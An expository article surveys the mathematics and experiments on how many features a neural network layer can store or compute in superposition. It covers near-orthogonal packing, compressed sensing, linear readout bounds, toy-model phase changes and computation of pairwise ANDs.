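# How many features a neural network can store in superposition

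## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, and how many can be read back?

Superposition is when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, need some idea of how many features a layer could hold if they want to list them all. Estimates range from a few features per dimension to a number that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Much of that spread comes from counting different things: directions that fit into a space, values that a later layer can read back, features that training keeps, or functions that the network can compute.

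A layer turns each input into a list of m numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of m dimensions. In language models m is often in the thousands. Early work on word vectors suggested that meanings correspond to directions in such a space: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, build on this idea. Each feature has a feature direction, a vector that the layer adds to its activations, scaled by the feature's value, whenever the feature is active. With n features, values x₁, …, xₙ and directions w₁, …, wₙ, the activations are

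x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

A feature's value is zero when the property is absent, and k is the number of features active on one input. This picture is idealised, because some quantities in language models vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

A readout, or decoder, recovers feature values from the activations. The simplest one takes the dot product of the activations with the feature's own direction. If all directions have length one and are perpendicular, this returns every value exactly, but m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which is zero when they are perpendicular and one when they coincide. Reading one feature then also picks up a share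 of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own, an error called interference.

Interference does no harm while the overlapping features are absent, and most features are absent most of the time, a property called sparsity. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models have information about several of them, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that such models process).

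### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful case has three features and two dimensions. Each feature is represented by a unit vector at 120° to the other two, so every pair has a dot product of −1/2. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call these vectors red, green and blue in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

If only red is active, with strength t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, turns these into t, 0, 0, the correct values at any strength. If red and green are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU gives 1/2, 1/2, 0, which identifies the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activations are zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one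 with no active features.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out a less obvious collision. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and green and blue at zero, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. The plane can still hold three features if no more than two are active together, because each point then corresponds to only one colour. A readout that uses this condition can recover the strengths more accurately than the dot product with a ReLU, which halved the strengths of red and green.

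### How many directions fit

Elhage and colleagues note that only m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, but a number exponential in m can be almost perpendicular. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof that this many almost perpendicular directions exist, by drawing them at random.

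Let each coordinate of each direction be +1/√m or −1/√m, decided by a coin toss. Every direction then has length one. The overlap of two directions is an average of m random signs, so it is zero on average and typically about 1/√m in size, which for m = 4,096 is 1/64, or 0.016. Large overlaps are rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random signs, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). Among n directions there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Adding up their chances (a step that mathematicians call a union bound) shows that the probability of even one bad pair is below n²·exp(−mε²/2). While that number is no more than one, some draw has no bad pair, so a suitable set of directions exists. Solving for n gives

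n ≈ exp(mε²/4).

With m = 4,096 and a permitted overlap of ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions, nearly seven per dimension. At ε = 0.2 it gives about 6×10¹⁷. At ε = 0.05 it gives 13, far fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular directions available anyway, and the random construction gives more than 4,096 only when ε is above about 0.09. An "exponential" number of directions can therefore mean anything from no gain to more than any network could use, depending on the overlap we choose to permit.

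How much better could a careful arrangement do? The Welch bound limits it from the other side. Among n directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

The bound follows from the matrix of all pairwise overlaps. This matrix has rank at most m and n ones on its diagonal, so the squares of its entries add up to at least n²/m. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution and averaging the remaining squares gives the bound. For three directions in a plane it equals 1/2, so the 120° arrangement is the best possible. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, the typical overlap of random directions. No choice of directions can improve the exponential much either. A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon, which Garg and colleagues use for a different purpose, implies that the mε² in the exponent is correct up to a constant and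 a factor of log(1/ε).

### Why fitting is not reading

The packing argument limits the overlap between each pair of features, but a readout is affected by all k active features at once. Suppose their values are at most 1. The dot product for one feature returns its true value plus up to k interference terms. If the overlaps behave like independent random numbers of size 1/√m, positive and negative terms partly cancel, and their sum is about √(k/m). For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16, small next to a signal of 1. But in the worst case every term has the same sign, and the error reaches k times the largest overlap. With overlaps of 0.2, five active features can produce an error as large as the signal. The fact that 6×10¹⁷ directions fit therefore guarantees almost nothing about reading back arbitrary combinations of features.

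How many features a layer can store in a usable way thus depends on the readout. The most powerful readouts come from compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed that

m = O(k log(n/k))

dimensions suffice to recover every input with k active features exactly. (The O means "at most a constant times".) The readout considers all the feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the set with the smallest total absolute value, which under the right conditions is also the sparsest. The formula has an intuitive reading, since naming which k of n features are active takes roughly k log(n/k) units of information. There is a condition on the directions too: any sum of a few of them must keep about the length it would have if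 they were perpendicular. Mathematicians call this the restricted isometry property. Random directions have it with high probability, but spreading directions as widely as possible does not ensure it, as Shi and colleagues observe of the 120° arrangement, whose three directions sum to zero.

A network layer does not run a search of this kind. It takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple function to each. For the next layer to use a feature in one step, a fixed linear readout has to be good enough, meaning one vector per feature whose dot product with the activations gives the feature's value. Garg and colleagues ask what this restriction costs. They require that the readout return every value to within ε for every input with at most k active features of size at most 1, and they prove that O(k² log n) dimensions suffice, while about

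(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

are necessary, up to constants that depend on ε. The price of linearity is roughly a factor of k. At a fixed k, exponentially many features still fit.

The proof that k² log n is enough follows directly from the packing argument. If the overlaps between directions all stay below ε/k, then k active features cannot cause more than k · ε/k = ε of interference, even if every term has the same sign. Replacing ε with ε/k in the packing formula and solving for m gives 4k² log n / ε².

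Necessity is harder to prove, because the vector that reads a feature need not equal the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions in a plane are only 60° apart. Each value can still be read exactly, using a vector perpendicular to the other feature's direction. They also construct large sets of features that a linear readout can separate even though their directions nearly coincide, but this requires long vectors. Proving that crowded directions must overlap therefore doesn't establish necessity, because the overlap that must be small is between each feature's readout vector and the other features' directions.

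So they study the matrix of those overlaps. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to respond to its own feature. Alon's theorem implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has high rank. If m is too small, the matrix must contain a pair of features that interfere by more than ε/k, and the same holds for every group of about n/(4k) features taken on its own. Now draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. No group of that size is free of lines, and Turán's theorem, a classic result on how many lines a graph of this kind must have, shows that there are a great many. Hence some feature's readout suffers interference above ε/k from at least 2k others. At least k of these push in the same direction. Activate those k together and the error exceeds ε, which contradicts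 the requirement. (The argument needs n to be large compared with k³.)

Actual layers follow the linear step with a bias, a constant added to each sum, and an activation function such as the ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that these additions do not remove the limit on the linear readout's worst-case capacity, although the ReLU did help in the plane. They take features that are either on or off and require only that a feature's score lie above some threshold when the feature is on and below it when the feature is off. The same lower bound holds. An increasing activation function keeps scores in order, so if the outputs separate "on" from "off" after the bias and activation, a threshold on the plain linear score would already have separated them.

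The ReLU does reduce the average error. Shi and colleagues work out a case in which two on-or-off features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, and each is active independently with probability p. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, about 99% at p = 0.01, because it fails only when both features are active and cancel.

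### Every input, or nearly every input

The k² result protects against every combination of k features, including the unlucky one in which all the interference has the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxes this demand. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed without regard to them, a linear readout is accurate to within ε on all n features, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

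m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ),

leaving aside any noise from other sources. The dependence on k is now linear, as in compressed sensing.

For m = 4,096, a million features and a tolerance of one half (enough to tell on from off), Vompa's formula allows 26 active features with a failure probability of 1%. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination, allows four. Both figures are conservative because they come from union bounds.

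Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for a readout with a ReLU. When features are on or off at random and the directions are well spread, the readout identifies the active set with high probability for k up to the order of m/log n. It succeeds on every set only for k up to about √m. Their example has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair of directions has an overlap of magnitude 1/7. A single threshold correctly identifies the six active features in this example, but their theorem for such arrangements guarantees success on every set only up to k = 3.

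| Readout | Must succeed on | Dimensions needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest explanation | every set of k active features | k log(n/k) |
| One fixed linear readout | nearly every set, with random directions | k log n |
| One fixed linear readout | every set of k active features | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |

For a trained network, the middle row is probably the better guide, since training lowers the average error and an extremely rare combination hardly affects the average. However, that row rests on Vompa's assumption that the directions have nothing to do with which features occur together, and real features break this assumption. For example, "Christmas" and "December" occur together and may lie in similar directions, which can help on ordinary text and hurt on "Christmas in July". Inputs designed to cause errors also belong in the bottom row.

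*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares learned directions with random ones. It proves a version of the Welch bound, a minimum on average squared interference, that holds even when readout vectors differ from feature directions. Random directions come within 0.05% of this minimum when each set gets its best linear readout. The paper also tests 40 matrices from released models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders (wide networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions). Their average squared interference exceeds the minimum by between 0.5% and 20%. For each matrix, the number of active features k at which no linear readout can recover some feature is also 4 to 40 lower than for random directions of the same shape. Random directions therefore look like a fair model of learned ones for typical inputs, since the difference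 in average interference is modest, but a somewhat optimistic one for the worst case.

Networks might also read features back nonlinearly, in which case the linear rows would not apply. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can do step-by-step sparse recovery over several layers, but acknowledges that nobody knows to what extent language models do this.

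### Exponential or linear in the number of dimensions

Elhage and colleagues mention early in their report that a space can have exponentially many almost perpendicular directions, and later conclude that the number of features a layer can hold is linear in m. Both statements are correct because different quantities are fixed in each.

The exponential count keeps k fixed while n grows. If exactly ten features are active on every input, then k log(n/k) rises only with the logarithm of n, and each added dimension multiplies the number of possible features. But suppose instead that each feature is active with a fixed probability p. Then k is about pn, and every new feature adds to the crowd that is active on a typical input. Substituting pn for k turns the compressed-sensing requirement into m ≥ C · pn · log(1/p) for some constant C, so the number of features per dimension is at most about

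n/m ≈ 1 / (p log(1/p)).

With the constant set to one, this gives roughly 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. A layer of 4,096 dimensions would hold about 89,000 features in the first case and 593,000 in the second, with several hundred active at a time in both cases.

These figures give orders of magnitude at best. The constant is unknown, and Elhage and colleagues derive the bound for a layer that recovers every sparse input with small error and whose directions have the restricted isometry property. The small networks they trained often ignore some features entirely to represent others well, which the bound does not account for. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not settle the matter for linear readouts either, because it holds only when n is large compared with k³, and that fails once k grows in proportion to n.

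Real features have different values of p. Their total activity determines how full a layer is, so a feature active on one input in a hundred uses up about as much of k as ten thousand features each active on one in a million. Elhage and colleagues estimate that people as little known as themselves are mentioned at roughly the one-in-a-million rate. At that rate, the same formula allows about 72,000 features per dimension.

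## How many features do small trained networks choose to store?

The formulas above give what a good arrangement of directions could achieve. Training might not produce such an arrangement. It might also drop some features that would fit, because storing them raises the error on others. Elhage and colleagues investigated this by training small networks on artificial data with known features. The networks were small enough to inspect in full.

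### The model

Each input is a list x of n feature values. A feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions w₁, …, wₙ, compresses the list into m activations. The network then reads every feature back with the same directions, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error in feature i. If a feature's direction shrinks to almost zero length, the network has dropped that feature.

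In one example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

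### Why overlap needs a nonlinearity

Without the ReLU, none of this sharing happens. Take independent features with mean zero and equal importance. The average error of the linear network is then proportional to

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit, shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that overlapping features can't lower the error here more than perpendicular ones do. The matrix WᵀW has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue λ lowers the error by 2λ − λ², which is at most 1. The total reduction is therefore at most m, and m perpendicular features already achieve it. Sparsity only multiplies the whole expression by p, so it doesn't affect which W is best.

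A ReLU changes the second sum because, as with the three features in a plane, it removes negative interference when only one feature is active. A small negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that several groups' trained networks ended up with such biases. If features are so rare that two seldom occur together, most interference causes no error.

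Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also bound how much a nonlinearity can help, replacing the ReLU with odd powers such as t³, which are easier to analyse. With the cube and very rare features (p below about 1/m³), the best network lowers the error as much as roughly m³ dedicated dimensions would. At any p, the reduction is at most a constant times m if the feature values have a suitably bell-shaped distribution. Since a perfectly stored feature lowers the error by an amount proportional to p, this limit is equivalent to perfectly storing about m/p features, which is again linear in m at a fixed p.

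### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues mapped the trade-off in the smallest possible case, two features and one dimension. The first feature had importance 1. They varied the second feature's importance I from 0.1 to 10, and the probability p that each feature was active from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

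A simplified version with on-or-off features shows where the boundary comes from. Dropping the less important feature costs min(1, I) whenever that feature is active, so min(1, I)·p on average. Storing the pair as opposites fails only when both are active and cancel, which costs (1 + I)·p². Sharing is therefore better when

p < min(1, I) / (1 + I).

The threshold is 0.5 at I = 1 and 0.09 at I = 0.1. Two equally important features should share a dimension unless they are active more than half the time, but if one is a tenth as important as the other, they should share only if both are active less than one-eleventh of the time.

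Shi and colleagues, who work out the case I = 1, point out that a network can do better on a dropped feature by using a bias to always output the feature's mean. A bias also helps the shared pair, but less. With the best biases for both arrangements, the threshold falls to about 0.38 at I = 1 and 0.08 at I = 0.1.

The features in the actual experiment took continuous values, which favours sharing because when both features are active, the error in each is only the smaller of the two values. Without biases, and with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected loss is min(1, I)·p/3 from dropping and (1 + I)·p²/6 from sharing, so the threshold is twice the one in the formula above. It is 0.18 at I = 0.1, and at I = 1 sharing gives the lower loss for every p below 1. This boundary is also approximate, because the trained networks could adjust their biases and the lengths of their directions.

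The best arrangement changes abruptly when a different one starts to give a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues found a similar jump in trained networks and called it a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

Several groups replicated these results, and some added qualifications. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their report, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases. He found another outcome, which occurs when both features are important and often active. The network gives both nearly the same weight, about 1/√2, and so returns their average for each. Some transitions in his solution are gradual. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

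In a replication, features can also appear to share dimensions when there are enough for each to have its own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a first run with 20 features in 20 dimensions. When features were absent 99% of the time, about 82% of them appeared to share dimensions. This happened because the network was trained too little. Rare features appear in few batches of data, so the network learns them slowly.

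### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues found more ways for features to share dimensions when they trained networks with more features, using n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions. A represented feature has a direction of length about one and a dropped feature has length about zero, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features represented. Dividing m by this number gives the dimensions per feature. As features became rarer, this figure stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, the features had formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension.

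To look at single features, Elhage and colleagues define the feature dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one. The sum includes j = i, so a feature perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1. In a triangle, each of the other two features has an overlap of −1/2, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at five fractions between 0 and 1, each belonging to a regular arrangement:

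| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Feature dimensionality | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves when confined to a sphere. A 30-dimensional layer contains many copies of such shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Features in different copies cannot interfere, which limits how many errors can add up on one feature.

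These arrangements hold fewer than three features per dimension, although the data contained more than 13 per dimension. They also depend on the set-up. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is partly specific to their model, and two of them later found that the shapes become cleaner when there are more features to fit into the same space.

Sharing dimensions also makes the network more vulnerable to small input changes that cause large errors. Elhage and colleagues searched for such changes and found that this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension.

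### Dimensions as a budget

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat the sharing of dimensions as an allocation problem. They assign each feature a "capacity", which Shi and colleagues show is the same quantity as feature dimensionality, and prove that the capacities of all features add up to at most m.

One proof of this uses the matrix P that projects lists of n feature values onto the m-dimensional subspace that W preserves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the capacity of feature i is at most the i-th diagonal entry of P. Those entries add up to the rank of P, which is at most m.

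A network could divide a fixed capacity budget among any number of features, for example by giving a thousand features a thousandth of a dimension each. How many it should store depends on how much such small shares lower the loss. Scherlis and colleagues show that in the best allocation, extra capacity would lower the loss at the same rate for every feature that gets part of a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would lower the loss at less than this rate, and a whole dimension if even the last small amount lowers it at more than this rate. Many features get part of a dimension when returns to capacity diminish, but each gets a whole dimension or nothing when returns increase.

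They work this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer squaring units than features. Here vᵢ plays the part of importance. For features with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

(K − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

K is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare large values. When K = 3, as in a normal distribution, both sums have the same weight and the loss has the same form as in the linear network, where overlap does not help. When K is above 3, errors on the features count more than interference, so letting features share dimensions helps. When K is below 3, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and does not store the rest.

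Sparsity raises kurtosis (K). If a feature is active with probability p and its values when active are distributed uniformly around zero, K = 9/(5p), which equals the threshold of 3 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and features share dimensions whenever their importance is below the level at which a feature gets a whole dimension but above about one ninetieth of that level.

The threshold of 3 is specific to this model, but the comparison of marginal benefits applies more generally. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their own network and that of Elhage and colleagues with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (smoothed ReLU) activation functions. In the Elhage network, capacity stayed near 1/2 over a large region. In the Scherlis network, it changed smoothly from 0 to 1, and the features that shared dimensions formed one large group in which any two could overlap. Group size affects interpretability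 because with small separate groups, one can choose axes that each respond to only a few features, while a large group makes neurons respond to many features at once.

### Features that occur together

So far every feature has been independent of the others. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were related. Those that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. When features were always active together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room, side-by-side directions if there was less, and a single direction for their shared component if there was less still. "Christmas" and "December" might therefore end up perpendicular, close together or merged, depending on how much else the layer has to store. Merging also makes the count ambiguous, because the network then has one direction for two features in the data.

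### Ten thousand features

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained a larger version of the same model, with n = 10,000 equally important features, of which k = 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with lengths near zero, even though all features were distributed alike in the data. The first group grew with m until, at a critical width, it contained every feature.

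Their explanation compares two costs. Dropping a feature costs an error proportional to k/n, whatever the width. Storing it costs interference of about (k²/(nm))·log(n/k), up to a constant, which falls as the layer gets wider. The two are equal when m is of the order of

k log(n/k),

the same expression that compressed sensing gives for exact recovery. With the constant set to one, this comes to about 265 dimensions for 10,000 features, or 38 features per dimension. The true constant depends on how feature values are distributed.

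The number of features per dimension was always above 1 and peaked near the critical width. Beyond that width the ratio must fall, because the network has no more features to add. A low ratio can therefore mean that a layer has run out of features worth storing, so it is weak evidence on its own of how many the layer could hold.

The peak also overstates how many features are usable. At the critical width, a stored feature's error is by construction comparable to the error from dropping it. As the width m increases further, the interference error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times the width, which leaves about four features per dimension in this example. The number of usable features therefore depends on how much error one accepts, as it did for the readouts in the theory, though the exact figure also depends on the unknown constant.

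Guo and colleagues also apply the two-feature comparison to a network with m dedicated features. When features are rare, adding one more feature opposite an existing one always lowers the loss, so a network without sharing never has the lowest loss.

Guo and colleagues also made some features more common than others, as in real text. Common features then took up more of the space and the network represented the rarest ones last, so it needed a greater width to represent them all. The total loss was still lower than with equal frequencies. All the features were equally important, so the experiments don't show how far importance and frequency together would shift the critical width.

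### Networks that switch parts on and off

Many current language models are mixtures of experts. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared toy versions of these models with an ordinary network of 20 dimensions, using n = 100 equally important features. The mixtures divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

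The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension. The mixture-of-experts networks stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and the ratio fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to the router, which divides the features among the experts so that fewer compete in each. In separate experiments with two or three features, the sharp phase changes also disappeared with more than one expert.

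In exchange, the mixtures had a higher reconstruction error at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The comparison is also uneven, because the ordinary network used all 20 dimensions on every input while the mixtures used only four or five. It still shows that two networks with the same total number of dimensions, trained on the same data, can store different numbers of features.

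## How many features can a network compute, rather than store?

The networks in the previous section only had to return the values they received. Layers in trained models also produce new features, such as the AND of "this text is in French" and "this passage mentions a dog", which is on only when both are on. Producing a new feature such as an AND requires a nonlinear step, unlike storage, and any interference in the inputs passes through that step along with the signal. The network also needs weights that determine which inputs it combines.

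Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons if neurons are not shared, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron responded to one feature. When they were active 10% of the time, a few neurons began to respond to several unrelated features, which is called being polysemantic. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

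Elhage and colleagues also traced how one such network shares a neuron between two features, a and b. In simplified form, the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), then adds half of its activation to the output for a and twice its activation to the output for b. If only b is active, at −1, the output for b correctly receives 1, and the output for a receives 1/4 instead of 0. If only a is active, at 1, the output for a correctly receives 1, but the output for b receives 4 instead of 0. A second neuron then subtracts a large amount from the output for b, and a final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. Most of the error therefore occurs on inputs where both features are active.

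The experiment shows that training can find shared computation, but it is weak evidence of how much a network can compute. Each feature had 0.8 times the importance of the one before, so the 21st had about 1% of the importance of the first. Large errors on most of the 100 features therefore hardly affected the loss.

### The AND of every pair

For two on-or-off inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is exactly their AND. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs this way takes 499,500 neurons, one per pair. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs far fewer. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of inputs A and B, one averages the activations of all the neurons that read both.

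Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given input with probability 1/10. About 100 neurons then read both inputs A and B, and about ten of those also read a third input, C. If A and B are on, all 100 output 1, so their average is 1. If A and C are on, only the ten that also read C fire, so the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0. If C and D are on, about one of the 100 fires, so the average is about 0.01.

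The random subsets vary, but a union bound shows that with at most two inputs on, all 499,500 averages fall on the correct side of 1/2 for every such combination of inputs, except with a probability below one in a hundred million. This gives 50 readable ANDs per neuron. With five inputs on, a pair that contains one of them already has an average of about 0.4, so the construction would need more neurons and sparser connections.

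In general, Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each neuron with probability log²n/√m. For a fixed k, the readout error is then at most of the order of log⁴n/√m, so an error of ε requires about

m ≈ log⁸n / ε²

neurons. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸n is about 2.5×10¹⁰ at n = 10⁶. A million inputs have 5×10¹¹ pairs. With the constant set to one and ε = 0.1, the formula gives five times as many neurons as one per pair. It describes how the requirement grows and does not estimate the size of a real layer. As the example with 1,000 inputs shows, the construction can save neurons at much smaller sizes than the formula suggests.

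These widths assume that each input has its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition, every neuron also picks up interference from them. The theorem for this case gives a width of √n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, but the paper's abstract gives a larger one, n^(2/3).

Errors can also grow exponentially in a deep network, because each layer computes with the errors of the one before. Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers, which round slightly wrong feature values back towards 0 or 1. These layers can handle up to about m^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 262,000 at m = 4,096. A network of width about n^(2/3)k² that alternates computation layers with error-correction layers can imitate a circuit that updates n on-or-off features over many steps, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for this result is a proof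 sketch with draft supporting material.

If language models correct errors in this way, small changes to their activations should have little effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues cite this pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as weak evidence of error correction. Borobia and colleagues mention a 2026 perturbation study that reports error correction for specific features in larger models.

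### A limit from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on what any such construction can achieve. Choose N pairs of inputs and require a network to output their ANDs in a prescribed order. There are N! possible orders. If one architecture must be able to produce every order through a change of parameters alone, each order needs a different setting of the parameters. With b bits there are only 2^b settings, so

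b ≥ log₂(N!) ≈ N log₂ N.

For a million outputs this is about 18.5 million bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, m × m weights in each and a fixed number of bits per weight has of the order of m² bits in total. It therefore needs at least of the order of √(N log N) neurons. Solving for N gives a maximum of the order of

m² / log m

computed features. At m = 4,096, with the constant set to one and logarithms to base 2, this is about 1.4 million, or 341 per neuron.

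The limit has the same order of magnitude if the network may make mistakes on a fixed fraction, less than one half, of the N inputs that each turn on one of the chosen ANDs. Only these inputs count because a network that always outputs zero would be right on most others. The proof selects a large set of orderings, any two of which disagree on more than twice the allowed fraction of these inputs. Even a faulty network's outputs are then enough to identify the ordering it was meant to compute, so different orderings still need different parameters.

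This argument does not depend on the AND. Adler and Shavit obtain the same limit for a network that only rearranges N features into any prescribed order. Storing N features takes about log N dimensions if k is fixed, so the exponential gap between storing and computing arises because the network has to control what happens to each feature.

Adler and Shavit also consider networks that must compute the right set of ANDs but can output them in any order. If errors are allowed and N is at most half the number of pairs, they prove only that the parameters need on the order of N bits. The maximum number of ANDs then rises to the order of m², which is 16.8 million for 4,096 neurons if the constant is one.

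The limit for ordered outputs is nearly achievable. Adler and Shavit construct a network that computes any N pairwise ANDs with on the order of √N · log N neurons, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log N), or about 4.5 for a million outputs. Each output gets its own random set of neurons, and the network routes both inputs of the AND to that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons fire only if both inputs are on, apart from interference. The network then averages over the set and writes the result in a new shared code. Thresholds remove the remaining interference exactly, so the network can perform many such computations in sequence without accumulating errors. Inputs that appear in very many ANDs would cause too much interference, so the construction handles them separately.

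The main version of the construction allows only two active inputs. For k active inputs, the requirement grows by a factor of about k·2^k·log n, which exceeds 10,000 at k = 10. The construction therefore does not realistically describe layers with hundreds of active features.

The network of Hänni and colleagues makes about n²/2 ANDs readable with only log⁸n neurons, far more than m²/log m for large n. The limit still holds because it applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every task in a family. Computing the AND of every pair in one fixed order is a single task, so the parameters don't need to record which task was chosen. But when the next layer has to use particular ANDs, its weights must record which ones.

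The limit for a family is probably more relevant to language models, because a model's architecture has to be able to learn whatever its training data contain. Adler and Shavit sketch how one might prove a version of it for language models, by training the same architecture on differently shuffled copies of a text collection. They leave open whether the resulting models would differ enough for the argument to work.

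### Exact thresholds for pairwise AND

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work out the constants for a simpler task in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. They store n on-or-off features along random directions, turn on k of them at random, and give each pair of features its own unit to compute the pair's AND. The unit adds the dot products for its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the threshold must lie between 1 and 2. The width m is the width of the stored vector and does not include the readout units.

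When log k is very small compared with log n, the required width is k ln n times a constant that depends on the threshold and on what counts as success:

| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16 | 4 |
| All outputs are correct with probability going to one | 8 | 2 |

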